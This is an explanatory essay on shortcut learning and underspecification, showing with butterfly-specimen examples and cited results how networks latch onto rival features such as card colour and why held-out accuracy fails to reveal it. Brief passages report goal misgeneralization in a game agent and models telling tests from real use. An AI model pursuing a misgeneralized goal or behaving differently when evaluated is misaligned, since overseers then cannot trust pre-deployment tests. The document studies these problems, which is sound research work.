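# Specifying a target by unrepresentative examples: what a learner generalizes to, and how to detect a wrong target before deployment

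## What a set of examples fixes and what it leaves open

In supervised machine learning, people build a system from examples instead of written rules. They collect inputs, such as photographs, label each with the answer they want, and adjust a program, today usually a neural network, until its answers match the labels. Related methods learn from recordings of behaviour to copy, or from rewards for success. Few people can write down what makes a butterfly a red admiral or a reply polite, but most can point to examples. The *intended target* is the category, goal or behaviour people have in mind when they choose the examples. The *learned target* is what the trained system responds to or pursues, as shown by its behaviour on new cases.

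A learner can most easily acquire the wrong target when its examples differ from later cases in some consistent way. A species recognizer trained on a natural history museum's pinned butterflies, labeled by experts, will have to name live butterflies in a meadow. A robotics team renders thousands of images of a mug, each with an exact label, to train a robot that will pick up real mugs. A company trains an assistant on demonstrations that reviewers picked for their quality, then expects it to behave well in everyday exchanges that no reviewer would have picked. In each case, the *source examples*, used for training, are cheaper or cleaner than the *deployment cases*, which the system handles in use. A difference between the two distributions is called *domain shift*.

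Catching a wrong learned target before release is getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the declining reliability of pre-deployment safety tests among the main developments of the preceding year, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### How source examples differ from deployment cases

Suppose every butterfly in the museum's photographs lies on a white background. Because the background never changes, it cannot help a system tell species apart, and it does no harm during training. But the photographs leave open what the system will do on other backgrounds. Every label fits both the rule "go by the wing pattern" and the rule "go by the wing pattern on white, and answer 'red admiral' on anything else".

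An attribute that varies with the label causes more trouble. If a curator mounted one species on blue card and the other on white, the card color predicts the species as well as the wings do. "Blue card" is then a *rival target*, an unintended target that fits the training examples as well as the intended one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain to treat it. A standard classifier can learn to use the drain as a sign of the disease, and it then does worse on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

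The examples can also lack variation. Pinned butterflies have spread wings, while live ones often sit with their wings folded, showing an underside that never appears in the examples. Wing position, like the white background, is the same in every example. But replacing the background with a meadow leaves the wing pattern as visible as before, whereas folding the wings hides it and changes how the evidence for the right answer looks.

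Some misleading pairings exist in the world, and others come from how the examples were collected. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a random sample would pair the bird with the background. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling, and better sampling would remove it. The blue card is also an accident of sampling. The survey also points out that water is the wrong cue only for someone who wants to sort by the bird. Someone who wants to sort by habitat could use the same pictures and labels, but would count the water as relevant and the bird's shape as spurious.

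### Two species, two card colours

The problem is easiest to see in a collection with only two attributes, wing pattern and card color. Species A has banded wings and species B has spotted wings. The curator always put A on blue card and B on white, and the museum photographs 500 specimens of each.

| | Blue card | White card |
|---|---|---|
| Banded wings | 500 specimens, labelled A | none |
| Spotted wings | none | 500 specimens, labelled B |

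A system that answers by wing pattern gets all thousand labels right, and so does one that answers by card colour. The museum might train a system on 800 specimens and test it on the other 200. The score on those 200 is its *held-out accuracy*, the standard measure of whether a system has learned something general or merely memorized. Both rules would again score 100 per cent, because the held-out specimens come from the same drawers and repeat the same pairing. The rules disagree only in the table's empty cells: banded butterflies on white card, which are A by wing pattern but B by card colour, and spotted butterflies on blue card, which are the reverse. These are *separating cases*, in which the intended target and a rival give different answers.

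Four rules fit the collection, because each empty cell could take either label: go by the wings; go by the card; answer A only if the wings are banded and the card is blue; or answer A if either is true. If the curator then found a few spotted specimens on blue card, labelled B, they would eliminate the card rule and the "either" rule. The wing rule and the rule that requires both signs would remain, and these disagree about a banded butterfly on white card.

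*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) tests learners on this layout, with coloured shapes in place of butterflies. When training fills two cells, the learner's answer in an empty cell shows which attribute it favours. When training fills a third, the answer in the last cell shows whether the learner generalizes by rule or by overall resemblance to past examples. A learner that looks for the simplest rule infers that the card is irrelevant and classifies the banded butterfly on white card as A, as people typically do. A learner that goes by resemblance stays undecided, because the new specimen shares its wings with the A specimens and its card with the B specimens.

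They also show why a single correlation figure for two attributes describes a collection poorly. By their formula, the correlation is 0.58 both for a collection with half of one species and none of the other on blue card, and for a collection with 79 per cent of one species and 21 per cent of the other on blue. Only the first collection has an empty cell, the second species on blue, and that empty cell leaves a rule untested.

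*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) extends the two-by-two table to any number of classes and cues. It calls a training set "diagonal" if every cue alone suffices to predict every label. One illustration uses three classes, with size, shape and colour as the cues. After training, the experimenter presents a small blue triangle, whose size belongs to class 1, its shape to class 2 and its colour to class 3, and the network's answer shows which cue it used. Scimeca and colleagues prove that every network that sorts all combinations correctly by colour also fits the diagonal set, as does every network that sorts them all correctly by shape, and that no network can do both. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100 per cent if the experimenter grades all combinations by colour and 33 per cent if the experimenter grades them by shape.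 The diagonal set has the same images and labels whether the experimenter meant colour or shape.

### Why a larger collection does not help

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its current name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They say a training procedure suffers from *underspecification* if it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. This matters when those predictors disagree on deployment cases.

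Lee and colleagues write the set of candidates down. Let $p$ be the distribution that the source examples come from, and let $L_p(f)$ be the expected error of a predictor $f$ on it. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set is

$$F^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The definition depends on the distribution, not the number of examples. A larger collection does rule out coincidences. If the first ten A specimens all happen to have a torn left wing, the next hundred will rule out "torn left wing". But more specimens from the same curator cannot rule out a rule that agrees with the intended one on everything the curator's habits produce, so even a million more would leave both the wing rule and the card rule in the set. Held-out specimens cannot distinguish these rules either, because they also come from $p$. One specimen from an empty cell can. In Lee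 and colleagues' example, cows always stand on grass in training and camels on sand, so the label of a single cow in the desert decides between an animal classifier and a background classifier.

Each combination of attributes that the collection leaves empty doubles the number of labellings that fit, so this number grows very quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and a collection that fills only two of them is compatible with $2^{1022}$ labellings. Most of these are absurd, but the data do not exclude them. No practical system would learn them, because every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some rules to others, which the next section discusses.

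D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from an older explanation of why systems disappoint in use, which they call structural. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous, and one diagnostic network came to rely heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things the photographs do not show, so the most accurate predictor on those photographs has to use the ink, and two systems trained in the same way should share the defect. With the butterflies, a predictor that ignores the card is just as accurate on the examples, but nothing in training favours it, so two copies could learn different rules. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this divergence by retraining production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training.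 Held-out performance stayed level, but behaviour on specially designed tests varied from copy to copy in every application.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked how pointing can teach a word. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone who points to two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". The pupil may suppose that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Wittgenstein concludes that such a definition "can be variously interpreted in every case", and that the pupil's later use of the word shows how he took it. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) has a linguist hear a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" in the presence of a rabbit. The word may apply to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, and further pointing will not help, since whoever points to a rabbit points to all of these at once. Demichelis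 (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, finds the linguist's predicament in an image classifier that was trained on wolves only in snow and learned "wolf" as a label for the snow. The parallel is limited, because wolves can be seen without snow in summer, whereas no scene contains a rabbit without rabbit parts. Quine's conclusion, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, is that nothing can ever settle the reference. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) shows that an ideal learner can pick a word's meaning out of infinitely many candidates, even with a very weak sense of which are plausible, provided that each wrong candidate has some chance of being ruled out at each exposure. The curator's habit prevents card colour from being ruled out, but only by accident,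 and anyone with a sheet of white card can change that. Quine also has an example that can be resolved this way. "Indian nickel" and "Buffalo nickel" name one coin by its two faces, and a doctored coin with the Indian on one side and no buffalo on the other would separate them.

### Defining a shortcut feature

A *shortcut feature* is a feature that predicts the label or reward in training but not in deployment. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three lines of work, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the distribution shifts, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt.

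Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use a definition by conditional independence. Let $y$ be the label, $c$ the core feature and $s$ the spurious one. Then

$$s \not\perp y \mid c \ \text{ in training}, \qquad s \perp y \mid c \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. Someone who already knows the core feature can still improve a guess at the label by looking at $s$ in training, and gains nothing by it in deployment. The ink marks satisfy this. The blue card, oddly, does not: in the museum's collection the wing pattern settles the species completely, so the card has nothing to add and the training condition fails. The formula thus captures D'Amour and colleagues' structural failure and misses the purest form of underspecification. (Worn specimens would change the verdict, because where the wings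 are hard to read the card does add something.)

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) requires nearly the reverse, that the label and the spurious attribute be independent given the core attribute. This definition covers the card but not the ink, and the paper itself calls it incomplete because other confounding factors may be at work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* avoids the difficulty by counting any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task as spurious, even if the correlation coefficient is one. This is the most usable of the definitions for perfectly paired attributes, but it requires someone to state what the intended task is.

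Li and colleagues define a shortcut by how a given model behaves. For the butterflies, their measure starts with all pairs of specimens that have the same wings but different cards. It is the share of these pairs to which the model gives the same label, minus the share that should get the same label. The same calculation is then repeated for pairs with the same card but different wings. A model that labels by card scores −1 on the same-wing pairs and +1 on the same-card pairs. Its shortcut bias is half the difference between these scores, which is 1, the maximum. A model that labels by wings scores 0 on both and has a bias of 0. The original collection contains neither kind of pair, so nobody could compute the bias without first finding specimens for the empty cells.

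### Four outcomes in deployment

Suppose the recognizer moves to a second museum, where the curators mounted both species on whatever card was available. It may classify specimens accurately by their wings, as intended. It may use the wings but misread them, perhaps because the specimens have faded. It may use the card and read it flawlessly, applying the wrong target well. Or it may have no stable target, so its answers on unfamiliar combinations of wings and card follow no single rule, and a slight change in lighting alters them.

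A wrong target is of particular concern in systems that act, because they can pursue it with all the skill they gained in training. This is usually called *goal misgeneralization*, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that it can occur even when the designers specified the goal correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats a well-known example from a video game, in which an agent that should have learned to collect a coin learned instead to go to the end of the level. The two goals had been nearly equivalent in training.

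Whether a system is applying the right target badly or the wrong target well depends partly on how it is described. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) mentions a system that learned to call skin tumours malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. It could be described as a poor tumour classifier or a competent ruler detector. The same review warns that behaviour alone cannot establish which internal goal a system has, if it has one. "Learned target" is therefore best used only to describe a pattern in behaviour.

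People usually look at accuracy first, but it does not distinguish these outcomes. Suppose the second museum supplies 400 photographs, of which 320 happen to repeat the old pairing of species and card and 80 do not. The entries are correct answers.

| Outcome | Old pairings (320) | Separating cases (80) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings, read well | 320 | 80 | 100% |
| Wings, read badly | 256 | 64 | 80% |
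| Card, read well | 320 | 0 | 80% |
| No stable target | 280 | 40 | 80% |

Three quite different systems show the same drop from 100 to 80 per cent, so the drop alone does not show what went wrong. Sharper photographs would help the system that misreads wings. They would not help the one that reads cards, which needs training specimens on the other card. D'Amour and colleagues point out that averages over a shifted test set can hide finer patterns, and here counting the separating cases apart from the rest makes the pattern plain. The absence of a drop is also weak evidence that a system has learned the right target. If the second museum had mounted its specimens the way the first did, the system that reads cards would have scored 100 per cent.

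The cause of a drop in performance is clear when the tester has changed something that cannot affect the right answer or make it harder to find. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a numerical problem, then stretched the scale of the problem's values without altering their order. This makes no difference to algorithms that use only the order, yet for them the share of variation that the model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching doesn't alter stayed at 0.45. Much of the first model's lead before the stretching had therefore come from information that the algorithms ignore. For algorithms that use the values themselves, the stretching also changes how well they do, and Tanaka and colleagues accept that a drop there could equally come from the model's failure to predict that change.

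Even a count by cell covers only the attributes that somebody thought to record. A score of 40 out of 80 on the separating cases suggests a system with no stable target, but a system that consistently went by the type of pin, an unrecorded attribute, would get the same score. Scimeca and colleagues found something similar with photographs of faces. Their networks fitted the diagonal set perfectly, but none of the three recorded cues (age, gender and ethnicity) was enough to explain the fit. The researchers suspect that the networks used a further cue that nobody had labelled.

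## Which of several fitting features a neural network learns

A network trained on the museum's thousand specimens could learn the wing rule or the card rule, and the labels favour neither. Even so, the outcome is fairly predictable. When researchers train networks on examples that several features fit equally well, most of the networks end up using the same feature, usually the one that is easiest to extract from the input. The card is a large patch of even colour and the wing pattern is a small arrangement of bands or spots, so a network that starts from random weights would very probably sort the butterflies by card. Researchers call this a preference, meaning only that the network's answers follow one feature more than another. (Agents trained by reward have such preferences too, as do language models that learn from examples in a prompt.)

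Two properties of a feature explain much of why a network learns it rather than another that also fits: *predictivity*, how well the feature indicates the label in the training examples, and *availability*, how easily the network can extract it. Because the two usually vary together in real photographs, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues built artificial data that let them set each separately (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023).

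### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Each artificial example starts as two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the feature that may become a shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the hidden numbers follow a bell curve whose centre depends on the label:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\, y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)
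$$

Someone who knew only one of the numbers would do best to guess the label from its sign. Predictivity is the probability that this guess is right, and it fixes the mean:

$$
\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big), \qquad \mu_i = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i - 1)
$$

The further apart the two classes' centres are, the less their curves overlap and the more often the sign gives the right label. A predictivity of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, corresponds to a mean of 0. A predictivity of 0.85 corresponds to a mean of about 1.04, and 0.9 to about 1.28.

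The network does not receive the hidden numbers. The experimenters multiply each one by an *amplification* factor $\alpha_i$, lay it along its own random direction $w_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions, and add the results:

$$
x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c
$$

Amplification stands for anything that makes a feature larger or repeats it within the input. It doesn't change predictivity, because a classifier that knew the two directions could recover both numbers exactly, whatever the amplification factors. The experimenters can also change availability by *nesting*, or passing a feature through one or more random nonlinear layers before adding it in. The network then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

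Some use of the shortcut is legitimate, since it does carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier. They present $n = 900$ probes that cover a grid of hidden values, code the decision $\hat{y}_i$ on each as 1 or 0, and compute

$$
\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big| \right),
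$$

$$
\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}
$$

A classifier that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of +1, and one that uses only the core feature has −1. In most of the experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With those settings and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight.

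The trained networks departed considerably from this. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. Adding layers increased the bias on the same data, as did using nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Networks also favoured a lightly nested feature over a deeply nested one.

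Hermann and colleagues then drew the two features as a circle and a square whose colours encoded the hidden numbers, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the pictures. Its bias towards the circle grew as they enlarged the circle. At four times the relative size, the network favoured the circle even when the circle's colour predicted the label less well than the square's. Background usually fills more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why so many classifiers depend on it. As the background became more predictive in photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much more steeply than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and turning the background grey each raised that accuracy.

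### Why nonlinear networks show the bias

Hermann and colleagues trace the difference between linear and ReLU networks to the *neural tangent kernel*. Training a very wide network approximates kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts the label of a new case from the training labels, giving more weight to training cases that resemble it. The kernel measures this resemblance. It breaks down into patterns called eigenfunctions, and the prediction is a mixture of them.

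For a linear network on the two-feature data, the prediction has only one component, the position of a case along the line between the two class centres. Changing a feature's amplification in the analysis therefore changes the size of that component's contribution but not the shape of the prediction. A ReLU network's kernel has two components, the same linear position and a term that depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the case and the class centre. Here, changing a feature's amplification changes the proportions of the two components and thus the shape of the prediction, and the feature with the larger product of amplification and mean has the greater influence.

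The analysis predicts a bias towards the shortcut whenever $a_s\mu_s > a_c\mu_c$, where $a_s$ and $a_c$ are the two amplifications and $a_s$ is the larger. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, an amplification ratio of about 1.24 is enough. The proof covers two-layer networks of nearly unlimited width, assumes that each class forms a tight cluster, and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

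Linear networks escape the bias only under those conditions. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse a linear network whose training examples form clusters of unequal size, as when most waterbirds appear on water and a few on land. If the clusters' centres $\mu_k$ lie at right angles to one another and the network minimizes squared error, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the magnitude

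$$
|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2},
$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance within cluster $i$. If the variances are zero, $\pi_k$ cancels and a cluster's size makes no difference. This is close to the tight clusters that Hermann and colleagues assumed. With centres of length one and an average variance of one, a cluster holding 45 per cent of the examples gets a weight of about 0.31, and one holding 5 per cent gets about 0.05. Lim and colleagues also show that the imbalance can survive a known remedy, which penalizes a network for overconfident outputs. Nonlinearity is therefore one source of shortcut bias, and a lopsided collection is another.

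### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca and colleagues used their diagonal training sets, in which all cues are equally predictive, to see which cue a network learns when the cues differ only in availability. They trained three kinds of network on coloured shapes and on faces: a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another.

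| Network | Coloured shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | colour; other cues at chance | ethnicity, gender, age |
| Vision transformer | colour; other cues at chance | ethnicity, gender, age |
| ResNet-20 | colour, then scale, shape, orientation | ethnicity, gender, age |

The order in which the networks favoured the cues hardly varied across ten random starting points. When the researchers left out the top cue, the networks used scale for the coloured shapes and gender for the faces. Different architectures gave such similar results that the order probably depends mostly on the cues themselves. The ethnicity result also shows that the available features may include one that nobody would want a system to use.

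The size of a cue cannot be the whole explanation for whether a network learns it. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used two cues of exactly 27 pixels each in a small black-and-white image. One cue was the overall scatter of the pixels, which lay evenly across the image, in its centre or in a corner. The other was a code of three small symbols, such as two plus signs and a cross. After training on both cues together, a network with one hidden layer scored 96 per cent on images with only the scatter and 33 per cent, no better than guessing among three classes, on images with only the symbols. The same type of network reached 100 per cent when it trained on symbols alone, but training took about 850 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter.

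Wolnitza and Dellen then made the scatter misleading in 23 per cent of the training images. The network now scored 85 per cent on symbols alone and 77 per cent on scatter alone. The misleading examples had led it to learn the symbols, the harder cue, but it still used the scatter as well.

In a starker version from 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each input, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Swapping the photograph did not change the networks' answers, which depended entirely on the digit. The result was the same with larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combinations of several networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task and, by concentrating its analysis on the networks' top-ranked spectral components, finds that they do learn the photograph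 feature. If so, a network can learn a feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

### Simplicity bias and the number of examples

Trained networks tend to learn simple rules, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Scimeca and colleagues connect it with the number of weight settings that implement each rule. They found that settings that sort by a favoured cue take up far more of the space of possible settings than those that sort by a neglected one, so training is more likely to reach them. They attribute this difference to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a rule's shortest description, since many more settings implement rules with short descriptions.

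Description length can also be set against accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest message from which someone who has the inputs could reconstruct all $N$ training labels. The message contains the rule, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and corrections for the rule's imperfect predictions, which take an average of $D(p)$ bits per example. The learner picks

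$$
\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_p \big[\, L(p) + N \cdot D(p) \,\big].
$$

With few examples the cost of the rule dominates and a cheap shortcut wins. With many examples the corrections add up, and a costlier but more accurate rule wins. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of examples at which the core rule overtakes the shortcut:

$$
N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}
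$$

Suppose the wing rule takes 4,000 more bits to describe than the card rule, and the card rule needs an extra 0.1 bits of correction per specimen because the curator sometimes ran out of blue card. The learner then switches to the wing rule at 40,000 specimens. In the original collection, the card rule is never wrong, so it needs no correction and the learner never switches, however many specimens it sees.

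To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. Each image also had a colour and a watermark that were correlated with the label to some degree. They estimated each rule's complexity from how quickly a fresh network learned it, so "simple" here means "learnable from few examples". Across their settings, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched rules had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help. Once the training set was large enough that memorizing the watermarks was worth the added complexity, networks used them instead of the digit's shape. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a single feature, whereas real networks mix features and move from one to another gradually.

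The training algorithm also affects which feature a network learns. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with a newer method, Muon, on images of digits with a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the dominant feature, which was the digit. As the pixel grew brighter, SGD concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon, which learns both features at the same time, did better. A bias towards the dominant feature therefore helps when that feature is the intended one.

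### Which feature training reaches first

Compression describes where training ends up, but a shortcut's advantage often begins in the first steps. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious part of an example to come first. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The network learns the spurious part faster if

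$$
\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.
$$

If the feature agrees with the label in 95 per cent of examples, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 75 per cent it must be twice as strong, and at 50 per cent no strength is enough. The proof assumes the very wide networks of kernel theory and a simplified "spiked covariance" distribution of inputs, and it covers only an initial period of training. Fazla and Hashemi do not strictly define "strength", so anyone applying the condition to a real collection must first choose how to measure it. They do show the expected order in a ResNet-50 trained on the bird photographs. For landbirds on land, the outputs from the background settled well before those from the bird.

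In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow training from start to finish, without treating the network as a kernel. Each example is a list of $d$ entries, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. Neither entry alone helps predict the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining entries are noise.

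In a very short first stage of training, each unit's weight on the third entry takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output. In the next stage, that weight grows exponentially. The weights that could express XOR grow at a similar rate, but the constant push on them is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so they start far behind. By the end of this stage, the network's answers follow the third entry. In the long final stage, the network is already right by a wide margin on nearly all the examples. These examples produce hardly any error, so there is little to drive the learning of XOR.

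LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100 per cent on examples that fit the shortcut and to zero on the exceptions. This happens even with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn XOR if the third entry carried no information. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights, trained by SGD on large batches of fresh examples. It also requires exceptions to become rarer as the input gets longer, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. The museum's collection is the extreme case, with no exceptions.

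For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and an idealized calculation for a single unit, but no full proof. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough share of exceptions, some units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network went on to classify the exceptions correctly. Wolnitza and Dellen's network behaved much the same way when its easy cue was sometimes wrong. Given a steady supply of cases that separated the two features, it learned the harder one but kept responding to the easy one.

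### What pretraining makes available

Most of these experiments start from random weights, but developers usually start from a network already trained on a large general collection, such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Marty and colleagues suggest that this *pretraining* supplies part of a complex rule in advance, which lowers $L_{\text{core}}$ in their formula, so the network switches to the core rule after fewer examples. The bird experiments of Hermann and colleagues partly support this. In a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, changes to the background still altered how far the answers depended on the bird, but pretraining helped overall.

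Whether pretraining helps with a particular target depends on which features it has made easy to use. One way to find out is the odd-one-out task from cognitive science, in which a person looks at three images and picks the one that belongs least. For a network, researchers compare its internal representations of the images, find the closest pair and count the third image as its choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used the task to test whether better image classifiers also represent concepts more as people do. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as texture and background colour.

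The example reflects a general difference between people and networks. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices and 20 million choices computed from an ImageNet classifier to find the properties that best accounted for each set. Each set required about 70 properties. Those behind the human choices mostly concerned what an object is, such as whether it is food. A larger share of the network's properties concerned how things look, such as being round, green or stringy, or mixed appearance with meaning. People who choose training examples may assume that a learner will group things as they do, but this evidence suggests that a standard network often will not.

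*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Lampinen and Greff's article, shows more precisely where models and people differ. For choices among broadly different categories, the unmodified models agreed with the majority of people between 36 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. For fine distinctions within a category, most scored between 46 and 58 per cent. On triplets that test the boundary of a category, several matched people closely. One classifier represented lizards as close to certain plants and fruits because they shared a texture, colour or background.

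They then changed what the models had learned. They fitted a small adapter to a pretrained model so that it reproduced human choices on a few thousand images, used the adapted model to generate odd-one-out choices for a million more images, and trained other models on the result. Agreement on the broad categories rose to between 66 and 69 per cent, higher than the 62 per cent agreement between individual people. (This is possible because the models are scored against the majority choice.) The retrained models also improved in 32 of 40 tests of learning a class from a single labelled example, and did better on test images drawn from different subgroups than the training images. These gains suggest that the intended features had become more available. But they reported no test in which a model was trained on a perfectly misleading pair of features, so it is still unclear how far the new organization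 would protect the museum.

Pretraining can also increase the availability of features that no person would notice. A photograph carries traces of its camera, sharpening and JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet so that each category tended to have its own JPEG setting, and varied how consistently it did. As the pairing became more consistent, the networks' answers depended more on compression, and accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same pairing. The networks also became more sensitive to traces the researchers had not manipulated, such as resizing and the make of camera. A similar effect appeared in networks trained on captioned photographs from the web, where, for example, football pictures tend to come from longer lenses than pictures of plots of land.

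### A white background, a render artefact and a subtle anatomical mark

A white background behind every specimen is highly available, but its predictivity is 0.5 and its mean stays zero however much it is amplified. These results therefore predict that the network will not use the background to choose between the species, but they don't predict how it will classify a specimen photographed in a meadow. If the museum fills a gap in its collection with field photographs of only one species, a white background will indicate the other species, and it should become the dominant cue because it covers so much of the image.

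A render artefact, such as an unnaturally clean edge, likewise cannot separate mugs from bowls if the same software drew them all in the same way. But if the robotics team renders the mugs and uses photographs for everything else, or renders each class with different settings, the artefact predicts the label. The compression experiments suggest that a network will then use it even if nobody can see it. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this. Stojnić and colleagues found that combining blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey during training greatly reduced sensitivity to such traces.

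Suppose instead that only a small spot on the hindwing separates two species. The spot always predicts the species, but it covers few pixels, and the network may need several steps of processing to tell it from dirt or damage. If card colour fits the labels just as well, the network should learn the card and neglect the spot. If the card is wrong often enough, as the scatter of pixels was in 23 per cent of Wolnitza and Dellen's images, the network should begin to use the spot but still give the card some weight. If nothing else separates the species, the network can probably learn the spot, but slowly. Pretraining on many labelled organisms should make this easier. Pretraining on human similarity judgements may help less, since its largest gains were in broad categories such as animals and plants. Blurring the training images, which helps against render artefacts, could erase the spot.

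## Preserved specimens as examples of living organisms

Museums hold millions of plants and animals that experts have already identified, and for many tropical species these are almost the only examples a network could learn from. Goëau, Bonnet and Joly (2020), in *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2020*, describe species with hundreds or thousands of herbarium sheets (pressed, dried plants mounted on paper) and very few photographs from the field. Specimens in real collections differ from wild organisms in many attributes, whereas the two-species butterfly collection had only one misleading attribute, the colour of the card. When a network trained on specimens fails outdoors, it may have learned the wrong target, or learned the right one but lack the evidence to apply it.

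### What preservation and photography change

Gruner, Körschens and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Active Learning for Fine-Grained Recognition*, assembled photographs of the same butterfly and plant species preserved and alive. The preserved butterflies had kept their colours, and their photographs show the whole insect, large and from above, at nearly the same angle. Wild butterflies appear at all angles and distances. Some look tiny, some are blurred in flight, and some show only the undersides of their wings.

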